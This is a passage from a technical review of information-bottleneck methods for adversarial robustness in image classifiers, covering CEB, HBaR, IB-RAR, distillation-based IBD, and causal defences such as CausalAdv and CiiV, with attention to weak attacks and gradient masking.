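For CIFAR-10, Korshunova and colleagues used an 18-layer residual network, followed by the same layers as in their MNIST network. They trained each version with ten random seeds, which determine details such as the initial weights. They excluded runs that did no better than guessing, most of which used the strongest compression. The remaining networks all had clean accuracy above 90%.

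They began with 20-step PGD from a single starting point, the attack under which Mądry's adversarially trained network scores 45.8%. Some of their undefended networks, which had neither a bottleneck nor adversarial training, scored higher than that, so the attack was probably failing. The training may have contributed, because 1,000 passes through the data without regularisation led the networks to overfit, and overfitted networks tend to be very confident, which flattens the cross-entropy loss.

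This result weakens the main comparison in Fischer and Alemi's study, which also used 20-step PGD and the 45.8% benchmark. Their undefended network scored only 8%, so the attack did work on some networks. But an attack is not a reliable way to compare defences if an undefended network can score higher against it than an adversarially trained one. Measured robustness rose steadily with compression in their study, but this does not resolve the problem, because a loss surface that gets harder to search as compression increases would produce the same trend as real robustness.

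Korshunova and colleagues then ran three stronger attacks in sequence:

1. AutoAttack's version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 5 restarts of 100 steps.
2. The same method on a loss built from the gaps between class scores, again with 5 restarts of 100 steps.
3. MultiTargeted, which aims at the wrong classes one at a time, with 10 restarts of 200 steps.

Each surviving image had withstood at least 3,000 gradient steps instead of 20. The undefended networks all fell to zero accuracy. The CEB networks varied widely from seed to seed, and the best, with ρ = 2, scored 15.8%. For comparison, the network from Mądry's group that Croce and Hein tested scored 44.04% under the full AutoAttack.

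Plots of the loss around test images suggest why the weaker attack had failed. Korshunova and colleagues took the 15.8% network and varied an image in two directions, one towards the worst perturbation PGD had found and the other random. The cross-entropy was flat over much of the ball, whereas adversarially trained networks typically have a smooth surface with a visible slope that PGD can follow.

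### Fischer's transfer test

Fischer had tried to rule out this explanation with the CIFAR-10 transfer test, in which transferred attacks did less damage than direct ones to a CEB network with ρ = 0. The transferred examples came from a less compressed CEB network (ρ = 5) and Mądry's adversarially trained network. Fischer reasoned that misleading gradients could not have protected the target from these examples, because making them did not involve the target's gradients.

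A transfer test can reveal obfuscation but cannot rule it out. If examples transferred from another network fool the target more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack must have missed something. If they fool it less often, the target may be robust, or the examples may exploit weaknesses that it does not have. Both kinds of attack will fail against a network that has misleading gradients and unusual weaknesses.

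The choice of source network matters too. Carlini and colleagues recommend generating examples on an undefended version of the target, because attacks on it work reliably, and choosing examples that it misclassifies with high confidence. They also recommend using a strong adversarially trained network as a source, which Fischer did. But Fischer reported no transfer attacks from an undefended network, and the other source was a CEB network whose own gradients may have been misleading. All the attacks used only seven steps of PGD, so the source networks may have misclassified many of the examples with only low confidence.

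Random restarts are a more direct test because they show whether the attack missed adversarial examples on the target itself. Korshunova and colleagues ran them on their own networks, not on Fischer's, which was much deeper and more compressed. The true robust accuracy of Fischer's network is therefore unknown, but the 2021 results leave little reason to trust the seven-step figure.

### How much robustness is left

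Korshunova and colleagues concluded that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence. They were less sure whether bottlenecks help at all, and called their comparison with undefended networks inconclusive. On CIFAR-10, some CEB runs were clearly better than the undefended networks even under the strongest attack, but other runs with the same settings were not, and nobody could say why. Poor initial weights may partly explain the difference, because bottleneck networks are hard to train. The attack may also still have been failing on some networks, in which case the 15.8% is too high.

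That second possibility is worth taking seriously, because all three attacks in the sequence rely on gradients and the sequence left out Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack. The gain may also not come from discarding information. The undefended networks had no regularisation of any kind, so the CEB networks may have done better because of their noise or because they overfitted less.

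The objective ignores perturbed images, so it gives no reason to expect robustness at 8/255 in particular. Korshunova and colleagues suggest that CEB networks might be robust to much smaller perturbations. As remedies, they propose penalising curvature in the loss surface or combining the bottleneck with adversarial training. They also cite Cemgil and colleagues (2020), who traced the weakness of the β-VAE (a generative model related to VIB) to a similar gap in its objective.

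### A later test, from privacy research

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, ran the full AutoAttack on face classifiers with a bottleneck layer. They were studying defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing the faces in the training data. One such defence, MID, puts a bottleneck with β = 0.01 just before the network's final layer. The table gives accuracies for a 152-layer network on two collections of celebrity photographs, at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255).

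| Attack | FaceScrub, undefended | FaceScrub, MID | CelebA, undefended | CelebA, MID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 95.0% | 83.8% | 80.2% |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 6.9% |
| PGD, class-score loss | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 8.6% |
| FAB | 0% | 16.9% | 0% | 30.6% |
| Square Attack | 0.2% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 70.5% |
| All four | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, failed against the MID networks, while both versions of PGD worked. A test with Square Attack alone would therefore have made the networks look highly robust. Carlini and colleagues had warned that gradient-free attacks do badly against networks that behave randomly, and the MID networks may be an example. At a budget of 0.00001, too small to matter for most images, each of the four attacks left an 18-layer MID network with about 65% accuracy on CelebA, but the four together left it with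 46.4%. This drop would be expected if the network draws a new random code each time it processes an image, because every extra attack gives it another chance to misclassify it.

Torp and colleagues also tried budgets below 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. At 0.0025, the 152-layer MID network did better than the undefended one on CelebA (13.9% against 5.0%) but worse on FaceScrub (0.6% against 12.2%). At 0.0005, MID did worse on both collections at both network sizes tested, though random mistakes may explain part of the difference. MID is a single layer added for another purpose, so these results are weak evidence about the best CEB networks. They do not support the idea that a bottleneck reliably protects against very small perturbations.

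Adversarial training can also mask gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, does so at some settings of its batch size, learning rate and loss weight. Networks that combine a bottleneck with adversarial training therefore need the same checks.

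## The view that the bottleneck is a supplement to adversarial training

Korshunova and colleagues suggested combining the bottleneck with adversarial training, and Wang and colleagues tried this in the same year. Adversarial training uses the budget ε, which does not appear in the bottleneck objective. If adversarial training provides most of the robustness, the bottleneck only has to add to it, for example by reducing how much the network memorises details of its training images.

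Adding the bottleneck to adversarial training yields smaller gains than those first reported for compression alone. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the gains are mostly below two percentage points, so whether there is a gain at all can easily depend on the quality of the baseline and the choice of attack.

### From objective to penalty

In VIB and CEB, the bottleneck objective is the whole loss, including the cross-entropy term, which comes from the bound on I(Z;Y). Ma, Lewis and Kleijn (2020) trained networks one layer at a time on a bottleneck objective alone, with HSIC in place of mutual information. When Wang and colleagues ran that method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it classified only 59.18% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.32% for ordinary training.

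Their own method, HBaR ("HSIC bottleneck as regularizer"), keeps the usual loss and adds the bottleneck as a penalty:

L + λx Σⱼ HSIC(X, Zⱼ) − λy Σⱼ HSIC(Y, Zⱼ)

L is either the cross-entropy or the adversarial training loss, Zⱼ is the output of layer j, and the sums run over all layers. The weight λx corresponds to the compression weight β. The λy term lowers the total loss when a layer's output depends more on the label.

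With adversarial training, the network computes L on attacked images but the HSIC terms on clean ones, so the penalty still does not depend on ε. The penalty is also much weaker. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues set λx to 0.006 without adversarial training, 0.0005 with the standard PGD version, and 0.0001 with two variants, TRADES and MART. TRADES penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. MART is similar but concentrates on images the network already gets wrong.

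### How HSIC measures dependence

HSIC is based on kernels, which are functions that score how similar two things are. A Gaussian kernel gives 1 for two identical images and a score near 0 for two very different ones. HSIC(X,Z) is large if similar images tend to have similar codes:

HSIC(X,Z) = E[k(X,X′) k(Z,Z′)] + E[k(X,X′)] E[k(Z,Z′)] − 2 E[ E′[k(X,X′)] E′[k(Z,Z′)] ]

Here X′ and Z′ are the image and code from a second, independent draw, and E′ averages over that draw alone. If X and Z are independent, all three products of kernels have the same average, so the terms, with coefficients 1, 1 and −2, sum to zero. With Gaussian kernels, HSIC is zero only if X and Z are independent.

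For a batch of n images, the estimate is:

(n − 1)⁻² · tr(K_X H K_Z H)

K_X is the n × n table of similarity scores between the images, and K_Z is the corresponding table for their codes. The matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the row and column averages, and tr adds up the diagonal.

For example, suppose we estimate the dependence between codes and labels in a batch of two cats and two dogs. Let the label kernel be 1 for two animals of the same class and 0 otherwise. If the code kernel shows the same pattern, the estimate is 4/9, or about 0.44. If all four images have the same code, the estimate is 0. It is also 0 if the code groups each cat with one of the dogs, because the code then gives no information about the class.

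This estimate needs no prior, decoder or added noise, which makes HSIC much easier to use than mutual information. But the two are different quantities. Dividing every code by 100 is reversible, so it leaves the mutual information unchanged. Under a Gaussian kernel of fixed width, however, the shrunken codes become almost indistinguishable, and HSIC(X,Z) falls towards zero. A network can therefore lower the penalty without discarding any information. The λy term discourages this rescaling, since shrinking the codes also lowers HSIC(Y,Z), but a low HSIC(X,Z) does not prove that a network has compressed its input.

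### What the robustness theorem establishes

Wang and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason to expect robustness. Their Theorem 2 concerns a network with a single output h(x), as in a two-class problem, and makes three assumptions:

- The output is a continuous, bounded function of the image, and also of the code at the layer in question.
- The kernels are universal, meaning that the functions they generate can approximate any such function as closely as desired. Those functions are bounded too.
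- The pixel values are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and the same variance σ². Photographs do not satisfy this, since neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

The theorem then states that for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε:

E[ |h(X + δ) − h(X)| ] ≤ ε · C(ε) · HSIC(X,Z) + o(ε)

The remainder o(ε) shrinks faster than ε. The factor C(ε) is d · M_Z · √(−2 log w(ε)) / (σ · M_F · M_G), where d is the number of pixel values, M_Z, M_F and M_G are bounds on the size of the functions involved, and w is any function that goes to zero with ε.

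The proof uses the fact that HSIC limits the covariance between any bounded function of the image and any bounded function of the code. Wang and colleagues apply this to the value of one pixel, clipped to keep it bounded, and the network's output. For Gaussian pixels, the covariance between a pixel and the output equals σ² times the average derivative of the output with respect to that pixel (Stein's identity). A low HSIC therefore means these average derivatives are small. If the derivatives are small, a small perturbation should not change the output much.

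The theorem fixes δ before averaging over images, so it covers an attacker who must apply the same perturbation to every image. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack instead compute a separate perturbation for each image. Suppose each of ten perturbations changes the prediction for a different tenth of the images. Any one of them changes only 10% of the predictions, but an attacker who picks the right one for each image changes them all. A guarantee against per-image attacks would need the maximum over δ inside the average, as in the adversarial training objective.

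The proof also has a gap. It bounds the average derivative for each pixel, then repeats the argument with −h in place of h and concludes that the average *absolute* derivative has the same bound. That conclusion does not follow. If brightening a pixel raises the output by one unit for half the images and lowers it by one unit for the other half, the average derivative is 0 but the average absolute derivative is 1. The argument only shows that a fixed perturbation cannot shift the *average* output far, and large changes in opposite directions can cancel in that average.

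The theorem can at best motivate the penalty. Even with a repaired proof, it would give no figure for a budget such as 8/255, because the size of the remainder is unknown. C(ε) also grows without limit as ε shrinks, so for small enough ε the inequality holds for any network whose code depends on the image and whose average absolute derivatives are finite, however fragile that network is.

### HBaR with adversarial training

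Wang and colleagues added HBaR to three kinds of adversarial training and ran each combination five times. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without and with HBaR. WideResNet-28-10 is a larger residual network.

| Network and training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 84.71% → 85.73% | 43.42% → 44.46% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 84.07% → 84.10% | 49.38% → 49.43% |
| ResNet-18, MART | 82.15% → 82.44% | 47.97% → 48.21% |
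| WideResNet-28-10, PGD | 86.63% → 87.91% | 47.25% → 47.60% |
| WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 85.66% → 85.61% | 52.71% → 53.53% |
| WideResNet-28-10, MART | 85.94% → 85.52% | 45.48% → 46.99% |

Robust accuracy rose in all six cases, by an average of 0.67 points, and clean accuracy rose in four. The standard deviations were between 0.05 and 0.2 points, so most of the gains are probably real. But the 0.05-point gain for ResNet-18 with TRADES could easily be due to chance.

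AutoAttack was not always the strongest attack. Against the PGD-trained ResNet-18, a version of PGD that uses the Carlini-Wagner loss lowered accuracy to 41.17% without HBaR and 41.80% with it. HBaR's gain under that attack was 0.63 points, compared with 1.04 under AutoAttack.

The largest improvement was on MNIST, where HBaR raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a PGD-trained network from 86.62% to 91.57%. The compression term alone raised it to 90.95%, and the label term alone raised it to 88.21%. This is some of the best evidence that penalising dependence on the input can help an adversarially trained network, although MNIST is a much easier problem than CIFAR-10.

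Some of the benefit on CIFAR-10 may come from preventing overfitting. During adversarial training, a network's robust accuracy on new images often peaks partway through and then falls. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Kuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) evaluated ResNet-18 networks under AutoAttack both at the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set and at the end of training.

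| Training method | Best point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.73% | 41.58% |
| TRADES | 49.58% | 47.02% |
| CEB with adversarial training | 48.87% | 45.85% |
| HBaR with adversarial training | 49.77% | 48.64% |

HBaR leads standard adversarial training by seven points at the end of training but by only two at the best checkpoint. Its lead over TRADES shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.2. Early stopping therefore achieves much of what HBaR's penalty does. Wang and colleagues reported results from the end of training, so their gains may partly reflect the lack of early stopping.

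More recently, *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) also reported similar robustness for HBaR and TRADES, with both at 49.75% accuracy under AutoAttack. HBaR was more accurate on clean images (85.07% against 83.51%), so the penalty may be more useful for preserving clean accuracy than for adding robustness.

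### HBaR without adversarial training

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on clean images only and removed parts of the loss to see what each contributed. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with HSIC measured at the last hidden layer and a 20-step PGD attack.

| Loss | HSIC(X,Z) | HSIC(Y,Z) | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 3.45 | 4.76 | 95.32% | 8.57% |
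| Cross-entropy and compression term | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.03% | 10.10% |
| Cross-entropy and label term | 43.71 | 8.93 | 95.50% | 1.90% |
| All three (HBaR) | 6.07 | 8.30 | 95.35% | 34.85% |

The network did no better than guessing when trained with the compression term but no label term. Adding compression when the label term was already present cut HSIC(X,Z) from 43.71 to 6.07 and raised PGD accuracy from 1.90% to 34.85%, which favours the compression view.

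The first row fits less well. The ordinary network had a lower HSIC(X,Z) than the HBaR network but was far less accurate under attack. If low dependence on the input were enough for robustness, the ordinary network should have been the more robust of the two. Wang and colleagues concluded that a network also needs high dependence on the label. But the ratio of HSIC(Y,Z) to HSIC(X,Z) is nearly the same in the two networks (1.38 and 1.37), so a better balance between the two quantities does not explain the difference. HSIC changes with the scale of the codes, and the ordinary network may have produced codes on a smaller scale. The other layers, which HBaR also penalises, may matter too.

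A larger problem is that the robustness disappears under a stronger attack, AutoAttack, against which Kuang and colleagues found that CEB and HBaR networks trained without adversarial examples had zero robust accuracy. The 34.85% in the table therefore probably reflects a failure of PGD, as happened on the networks that Korshunova and colleagues tested. The ablation shows which terms make a network hard to attack with 20-step PGD, but a network can be hard to attack this way without being robust. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (Zha, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reported 26.65% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for spiking networks, which compute with brief pulses. This result calls for the same caution because the attack used only seven PGD steps with approximate gradients.

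Wang and colleagues themselves described the gains without adversarial training as modest. The case for HBaR therefore rests on its results with adversarial training.

### Penalising selected layers

HBaR penalises every layer equally. *IB-RAR* (Xu, Perin and Picek, 2023) used the same kind of HSIC-based loss but tested which layers benefit from it. Xu and colleagues trained a separate network for each block of layers in VGG16, an older image architecture, and applied the penalty to that block alone. Without adversarial training, penalising any of the first four convolutional blocks left accuracy at or below 0.05% under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10. Penalising the fifth block gave 8.25%, and penalising the first and second fully connected layers separately gave 9.85% and 3.27%. Xu and colleagues call these three "robust layers".

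They also added a mask that switches off the 5% of channels in the last convolutional layer whose HSIC with the label is lowest. With the mask and the penalty on the three robust layers, VGG16 reached 35.86% accuracy under PGD, compared with 25.61% when the penalty covered all layers.

Xu and colleagues got only 5.37% with a ResNet-18 trained in the same way. They also tested their defence against a version of PGD that maximises the full loss, including the HSIC terms. Ten steps of this attack cut VGG16's accuracy from 35.86% to 15.38%, but with 100 steps the accuracy was 22.64%. A longer attack should not do worse, so the attack had probably not converged, and the network's true robust accuracy may be well below 15.38%.

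Combined with adversarial training, IB-RAR raised accuracy by an average of 3.07 points for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, and by 2.66 points across four combinations of network and data set. Both averages cover three kinds of adversarial training and five attacks: PGD, FGSM, FAB, Carlini-Wagner, and a momentum variant of FGSM. Neither includes the full AutoAttack.

The CW attack does not seem to have converged on ResNet-18. With standard adversarial training, the network's accuracy was 75.05% on clean images and 74.09% under CW. FAB reduced it to 42.26%, so CW missed adversarial examples for about a third of the images. CW worked better on VGG16, where it reduced accuracy to 37.80%, so its settings may have suited only that network. Where CW failed, its figures mostly track clean accuracy. For ResNet-18 with MART, IB-RAR appeared to gain 3.78 points under CW, close to its 3.89-point gain on clean images.

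The baselines are a more serious problem. More than half of the total gain behind the 2.66-point average comes from one network, a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. Xu and colleagues' baseline for that network, trained with standard adversarial training, scored 9.74% under ten-step PGD. Wang and colleagues had measured 26.05% with the same architecture, budget and number of steps, and no bottleneck. Even the best IB-RAR network on CIFAR-100 reached only 23.44%. The largest gains therefore show that IB-RAR can improve a poorly trained network, which is less useful than improving a good one. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training or TRADES, the gains under attacks other than CW were between 0.15 and 0.48 points, about the same size as most of HBaR's.

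### Learning from a robust teacher

Kuang and colleagues obtained higher robust accuracy with information bottleneck distillation (IBD). In distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" that is already trained. IBD uses an adversarially trained teacher.

IBD starts from CEB, which gives the codes of all images in a class the same target. Kuang and colleagues considered this too crude for photographs and used the teacher's internal features for that particular image as the target instead. The student's loss is:

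(1 − w) CE(h(x), q) + w CE(h(x_adv), q) + β Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖tᵢ − zⱼ‖²

CE is the cross-entropy, h is the student, and q is the set of class probabilities, or "soft labels", that the teacher gives for the clean image, such as 80% cat, 15% dog and 5% everything else. In the last term, tᵢ is the output of the teacher's layer i and zⱼ is the output of the student's layer j, both for the attacked image and converted to the same size. The weights Aᵢⱼ come from an attention module, a small trainable component that determines which teacher layers each student layer imitates. Kuang and colleagues set w to 0.9 and β to 0.8.

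They derived the last term as an upper bound on I(Z;X|T), where T stands for the teacher's features. The student computes its code from the image alone, so:

I(Z;X|T) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;T)

The penalty therefore applies only to information that the student keeps and the teacher's features lack. In CEB, the unpenalised information is the information about the label, at most 3.32 bits for ten classes. Here it could be very large, because the early layers of a wide residual network output more numbers than the image contains. If those layers preserve the whole image, a student can copy them and incur no penalty without compressing anything. Whether IBD compresses the input thus depends on how much the teacher discards. Kuang and colleagues trained the teacher without a bottleneck, using TRADES and a method that also perturbs the network's weights.

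The ResNet-18 student reached 52.11% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.08% for its WideResNet-34-10 teacher. Gradient obfuscation is unlikely to explain the student's result, because its accuracy was higher (58.34%) under the gradient-free Square Attack and remained stable under PGD with up to 500 steps. In another test, the student trained without adversarial examples and reached 25.49% under AutoAttack, while CEB and HBaR scored zero. But the teacher had trained on adversarial examples, so the student benefited from them indirectly.

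Takahashi and colleagues extended IBD in 2026 by adding a second teacher, trained only on clean images, to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in robust training. In this "joint distillation", the student learns soft labels and features from the clean teacher on clean images and from the robust teacher on attacked ones. Compared with their reproduction of IBD, clean accuracy rose from 83.25% to 84.02%, and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 51.81% to 51.89%, a gain too small to mean much. When they applied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to fewer parts of the network and used more PGD steps in training, the original IBD was more robust, at 51.78% against 51.39%. The second teacher therefore seems to improve clean accuracy but make little difference under attack. It also lengthens training by about half.

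### How much the bottleneck contributes

Distillation combines two possible sources of robustness, the bottleneck and the adversarially trained teacher. Kuang and colleagues ran tests that help separate their effects. The table shows how their ResNet-18 student performed on CIFAR-10 when they changed one part of the method at a time.

| Version of IBD | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.17% | 52.11% |
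| No feature matching | 83.37% | 51.48% |
| True labels instead of the teacher's soft labels | 85.25% | 48.35% |
| Soft labels from a non-robust teacher | 86.38% | 43.79% |

Removing the feature-matching term, which stands in for compression, lowered robustness by 0.63 points. Replacing the robust teacher's soft labels with true labels lowered it by 3.76 points and left the student less robust than plain TRADES. Kuang and colleagues present the soft labels as a way to maximise I(Z;Y), so they would count them as part of the bottleneck. However, the usual bound on I(Z;Y) uses the true labels, and nothing in the objective favours a robust teacher's probabilities over an ordinary teacher's. The 8-point difference between the two kinds of soft label must come from the robust teacher's adversarial training.

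The attention module appears to contribute even less. In one of Takahashi and colleagues' two training setups, all its weights became equal after about a dozen passes through the data. Removing the module from the original IBD left clean accuracy unchanged and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.81% to 51.93%, but the module improved their own two-teacher versions by about half a point.

Comparisons with other methods give a similar estimate. RSLAD, an earlier distillation method, trains a student on a robust teacher's soft labels but has no bottleneck term. The next table lists AutoAttack accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from Kuang and colleagues (2023) and Takahashi and colleagues (2026).

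| Method | Robust teacher | Bottleneck term | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | no | no | 49.58% | 49.75% |
| HBaR | no | yes | 49.77% | 49.75% |
| RSLAD | yes | no | 51.52% | 51.49% |
| IBD | yes | yes | 52.11% | 51.78% |

RSLAD beats TRADES by 1.7 to 1.9 points, while the bottleneck methods beat their closest counterparts by 0 to 0.6. The methods differ in other details, so these gaps only roughly estimate what the teacher and the bottleneck each add. But they are consistent with the ablation result that most of IBD's advantage comes from the teacher.

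However, the teacher's robustness does not fully determine the student's. When Kuang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 teacher that scored 48.71%, a ResNet-18 student reached 50.52%. A much larger teacher that scored 64.25% produced a student with only 51.96%. Kuang and colleagues suggest that soft labels reduce overfitting, which could explain how a student overtakes its teacher, and that a small student cannot take full advantage of a very large teacher.

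All these gains are small compared with what other changes have achieved. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 survey of RobustBench scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, more than 20 points above the distilled ResNet-18. Much of that gap may come from network size and extra training data, so a network of the same size makes a fairer comparison. A copy of the leaderboard on Nicholas Carlini's website, titled *Initial Query*, lists a ResNet-18 from 2021 trained on an additional 100 million computer-generated images. It scored 87.35% on clean images and 58.50% under AutoAttack combined with a further attack, about four and six points higher than IBD, respectively. Kuang and colleagues used no extra data, so a bottleneck penalty might still improve a network trained on those images.

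## The view that spurious correlations limit the gains

Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* that the bottleneck's gains are limited because it compresses robust and non-robust features together. On their account, the code still contains misleading cues that correlate with the label, and an attacker alters those cues. If so, compressing harder will not help much, and training has to separate the features that determine the label from those that only correlate with it.

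### Content and style

Hua and colleagues divide the information in an image into content and style. Content is what makes a picture a picture of a dog, and style is everything else, such as the background, colours and camera angle. In their example, a network learns to recognise a dog partly by the grass it stands on, which a person would ignore. They assume that content is robust and style is not, so an attacker can change the prediction by altering the style without changing the dog. In their view, methods such as VIB and CEB do not address this problem because they do not try to separate content from style.

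The argument works better for faint patterns than for grass, which is a spurious feature but a robust one. In *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, which Hua and colleagues built on, Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021) pointed to local textures, small edges and weak shadows. Handwritten 1s, for instance, contain many vertical edges. A network may learn to count these edges instead of learning the digit's shape, and an attacker can add a few faint edges far more easily than redraw the digit.

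According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), the prevailing view is that non-robust features are "spurious shortcuts". The paper also identifies a set of unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, which suggests that non-robust features can mislead a network even without an attack. But standard networks are more accurate on clean images overall, so these features must help more often than they mislead.

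Some evidence also suggests that spurious and non-robust features are not the same. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that adversarial training can make networks worse at handling changes in a spurious correlation, as when cows appear on beaches. If non-robust features were the spurious ones, adversarial training should help in these cases, because it makes a network rely less on non-robust features. One possible reason it can hurt is that a network that can no longer use faint patterns relies more on large ones, including grassy backgrounds.

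### An attack as a change in the link between style and label

The causal account of adversarial examples is older than its application to the bottleneck. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, set it out as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first causes the second. Their graph has these arrows:

- Content C and style S, which are independent of each other, both cause the image X.
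- Content alone causes the label Y.
- The image, the label and the network's weights θ together cause the perturbation E, which the attacker adds to X to make the attacked image.

Style does not cause the label, but the two become correlated once the image is known. Suppose that content and style are each 0 or 1, decided by separate coin tosses, that the image shows only their sum, and that the label equals the content. Style by itself carries no information about the label. But when the sum is 1, content and style must differ, so style predicts the label perfectly.

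A network trained to predict labels from images can exploit this correlation. Zhang and colleagues split its task into two parts:

P(Y|X) = Σₛ P(s|X) · P(Y|X,s)

The first factor is the probability of each style given the image, and the second is how the label depends on the image and the style together. An attacker could in principle change either. Changing the first would mean, for example, giving a cat the texture of an elephant, which people would notice and a small perturbation budget rules out. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacker changes the second, making the link between style and label very different from that in natural images.

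As a rough illustration, suppose a faint texture appears in most photographs of cats and few of dogs. An attacker adds it to the dogs and removes it from the cats. The texture is about as common as before and still almost invisible, but it now appears mostly in dogs. A network that relied on it to recognize cats will do worse than one that never learned it.

Zhang and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network trained on seemingly mislabelled images still did well on normal ones. The visible content contradicted the labels, so the network must have learned from the link between style and label, which also holds in the test images.

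Their defence, also called CausalAdv, tries to make that link the same in natural and attacked images. It adds a second classifier to adversarial training, which predicts the label from an estimate of the image's style and learns from both kinds of image. Without this classifier, and with the main one trained only on attacked images, the method is identical to the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. For a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, adding the second classifier raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.58% to 51.56%, and adding it to TRADES raised accuracy from 52.46% to 54.09%. These gains are larger than most of those from HBaR, but clean accuracy fell from 83.56% to 80.42% at the best checkpoint when the method was added to standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18.

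### Why an instrumental variable

Hua and colleagues drew a different graph, in which style causes both the image and Y, and the image also causes Y. Style is then a confounder, a common cause that makes the image and Y correlate more or less than their causal connection alone would. They wanted to cut the path from style to Y, whereas Zhang and colleagues had kept the link and tried to stabilise it.

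The new arrow is questionable. Hua and colleagues define Y as the network's prediction, but the network's only input is the image, so style can affect the prediction only through the image. If Y is instead the true label, the arrow from image to label looks wrong, because editing a photograph does not change which animal was photographed. The graph is best read as a simplified model of what a network learns.

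In that model, the problem is to measure the effect of the image on Y without the contribution of style. Researchers cannot compare images that share the same style, because style is unobserved and nobody has a list of the faint patterns that a network uses. Hua and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, which is a source of variation that affects the outcome only through the cause under study and is independent of the confounders.

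In medicine, for example, sicker patients may be more likely to take a drug, which makes the drug look worse than it is. Suppose a lottery gives some patients a discount on it. The lottery is unrelated to how sick anyone is, and it can affect recovery only by leading more people to take the drug. Comparing recovery between winners and losers therefore reveals the drug's effect, even if nobody has measured how sick the patients were.

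Tang and colleagues had worked out the corresponding argument for images in a linear model, which Hua and colleagues adopted. In simplified notation:

x = a·s + u
y = w·x + b·s + v

Here s is style, and u and v stand for unrelated influences. The number w is the effect the network should learn, and b is the misleading contribution of style. Fitting a line to pairs of x and y mixes the two. If a = 1, w = 1 and b = 2, and s and u are independent and have equal variance, the fitted slope is 2, twice the true effect.

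Now add an instrument r, so that x becomes x_r = a·s + c·r + u. Comparing the same image with and without r gives:

y_r − y = w · (x_r − x) = w·c·r

The style term b·s is the same in both cases, so it cancels and style does not need to be observed. If c = 1 and r = 0.5, x and y both rise by 0.5, and the ratio of the increases is 1, the correct value of w.

### CiiV, which intervenes on the image

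Tang and colleagues were the first to put the idea into practice, in a defence called CiiV (causal intervention by instrumental variable). They objected that the usual account of non-robust features is circular, because it identifies these features by attacking a network and then uses them to explain why attacks work. They proposed that non-robust features are confounding effects, which would define them without reference to an attacker.

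To illustrate this, Tang and colleagues built a toy data set in which a geometric shape determined the class and blocks of colour only correlated with it. PGD perturbations against an ordinary network mainly changed the colour blocks, while those against a CiiV network had to change the shapes. The result confirms that an attack will exploit a spurious feature if there is one. But they had added that feature themselves, so the experiment cannot show how many of the non-robust features in real photographs are spurious.

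CiiV imitates the human eye, which sees in most detail at the centre of its gaze. It multiplies the image by a mask that samples densely around one point and sparsely elsewhere, and it repeats this for nine different points. The choice of mask is the instrument. Tang and colleagues assume that the causal part of the network's output, D, grows in proportion to the share of the image that the mask covers, m, while the confounding part, k, stays the same:

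output ≈ m·D + k

For two masks i and j, the CiiV penalty is the size of mⱼ · outputᵢ − mᵢ · outputⱼ. When the formula above is substituted, the causal part cancels and leaves (mⱼ − mᵢ) · k, so for a given pair of masks the penalty depends only on the confounding part. Suppose D = 10, k = 2, and the masks cover 0.5 and 0.8 of the image. The outputs are then 7 and 10, and the penalty is 0.8 × 7 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.6, whereas it would be zero if k were 0.

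The table gives Tang and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.42% | 0.04% | 0.0% |
| CiiV | 86.89% | 50.75% | 43.23% |
| Adversarial training | 83.94% | 47.19% | 43.18% |
| CiiV with adversarial training | 81.35% | 59.72% | 54.21% |

On these figures, CiiV matches adversarial training under AutoAttack without training on any adversarial examples. But when Hua and colleagues later ran CiiV on a deeper network, a ResNet-34, it scored 33.14% under AutoAttack on the same data set, ten points lower.

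The causal penalty's contribution is also unclear. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, an ordinary network scored 0.0% under AutoAttack. Training on masked images without the penalty raised this to 18.32%, and adding the penalty raised it to 23.05%. Tang and colleagues regard masking alone as an approximation of the full method, but one could also describe it as ordinary data augmentation that works well.

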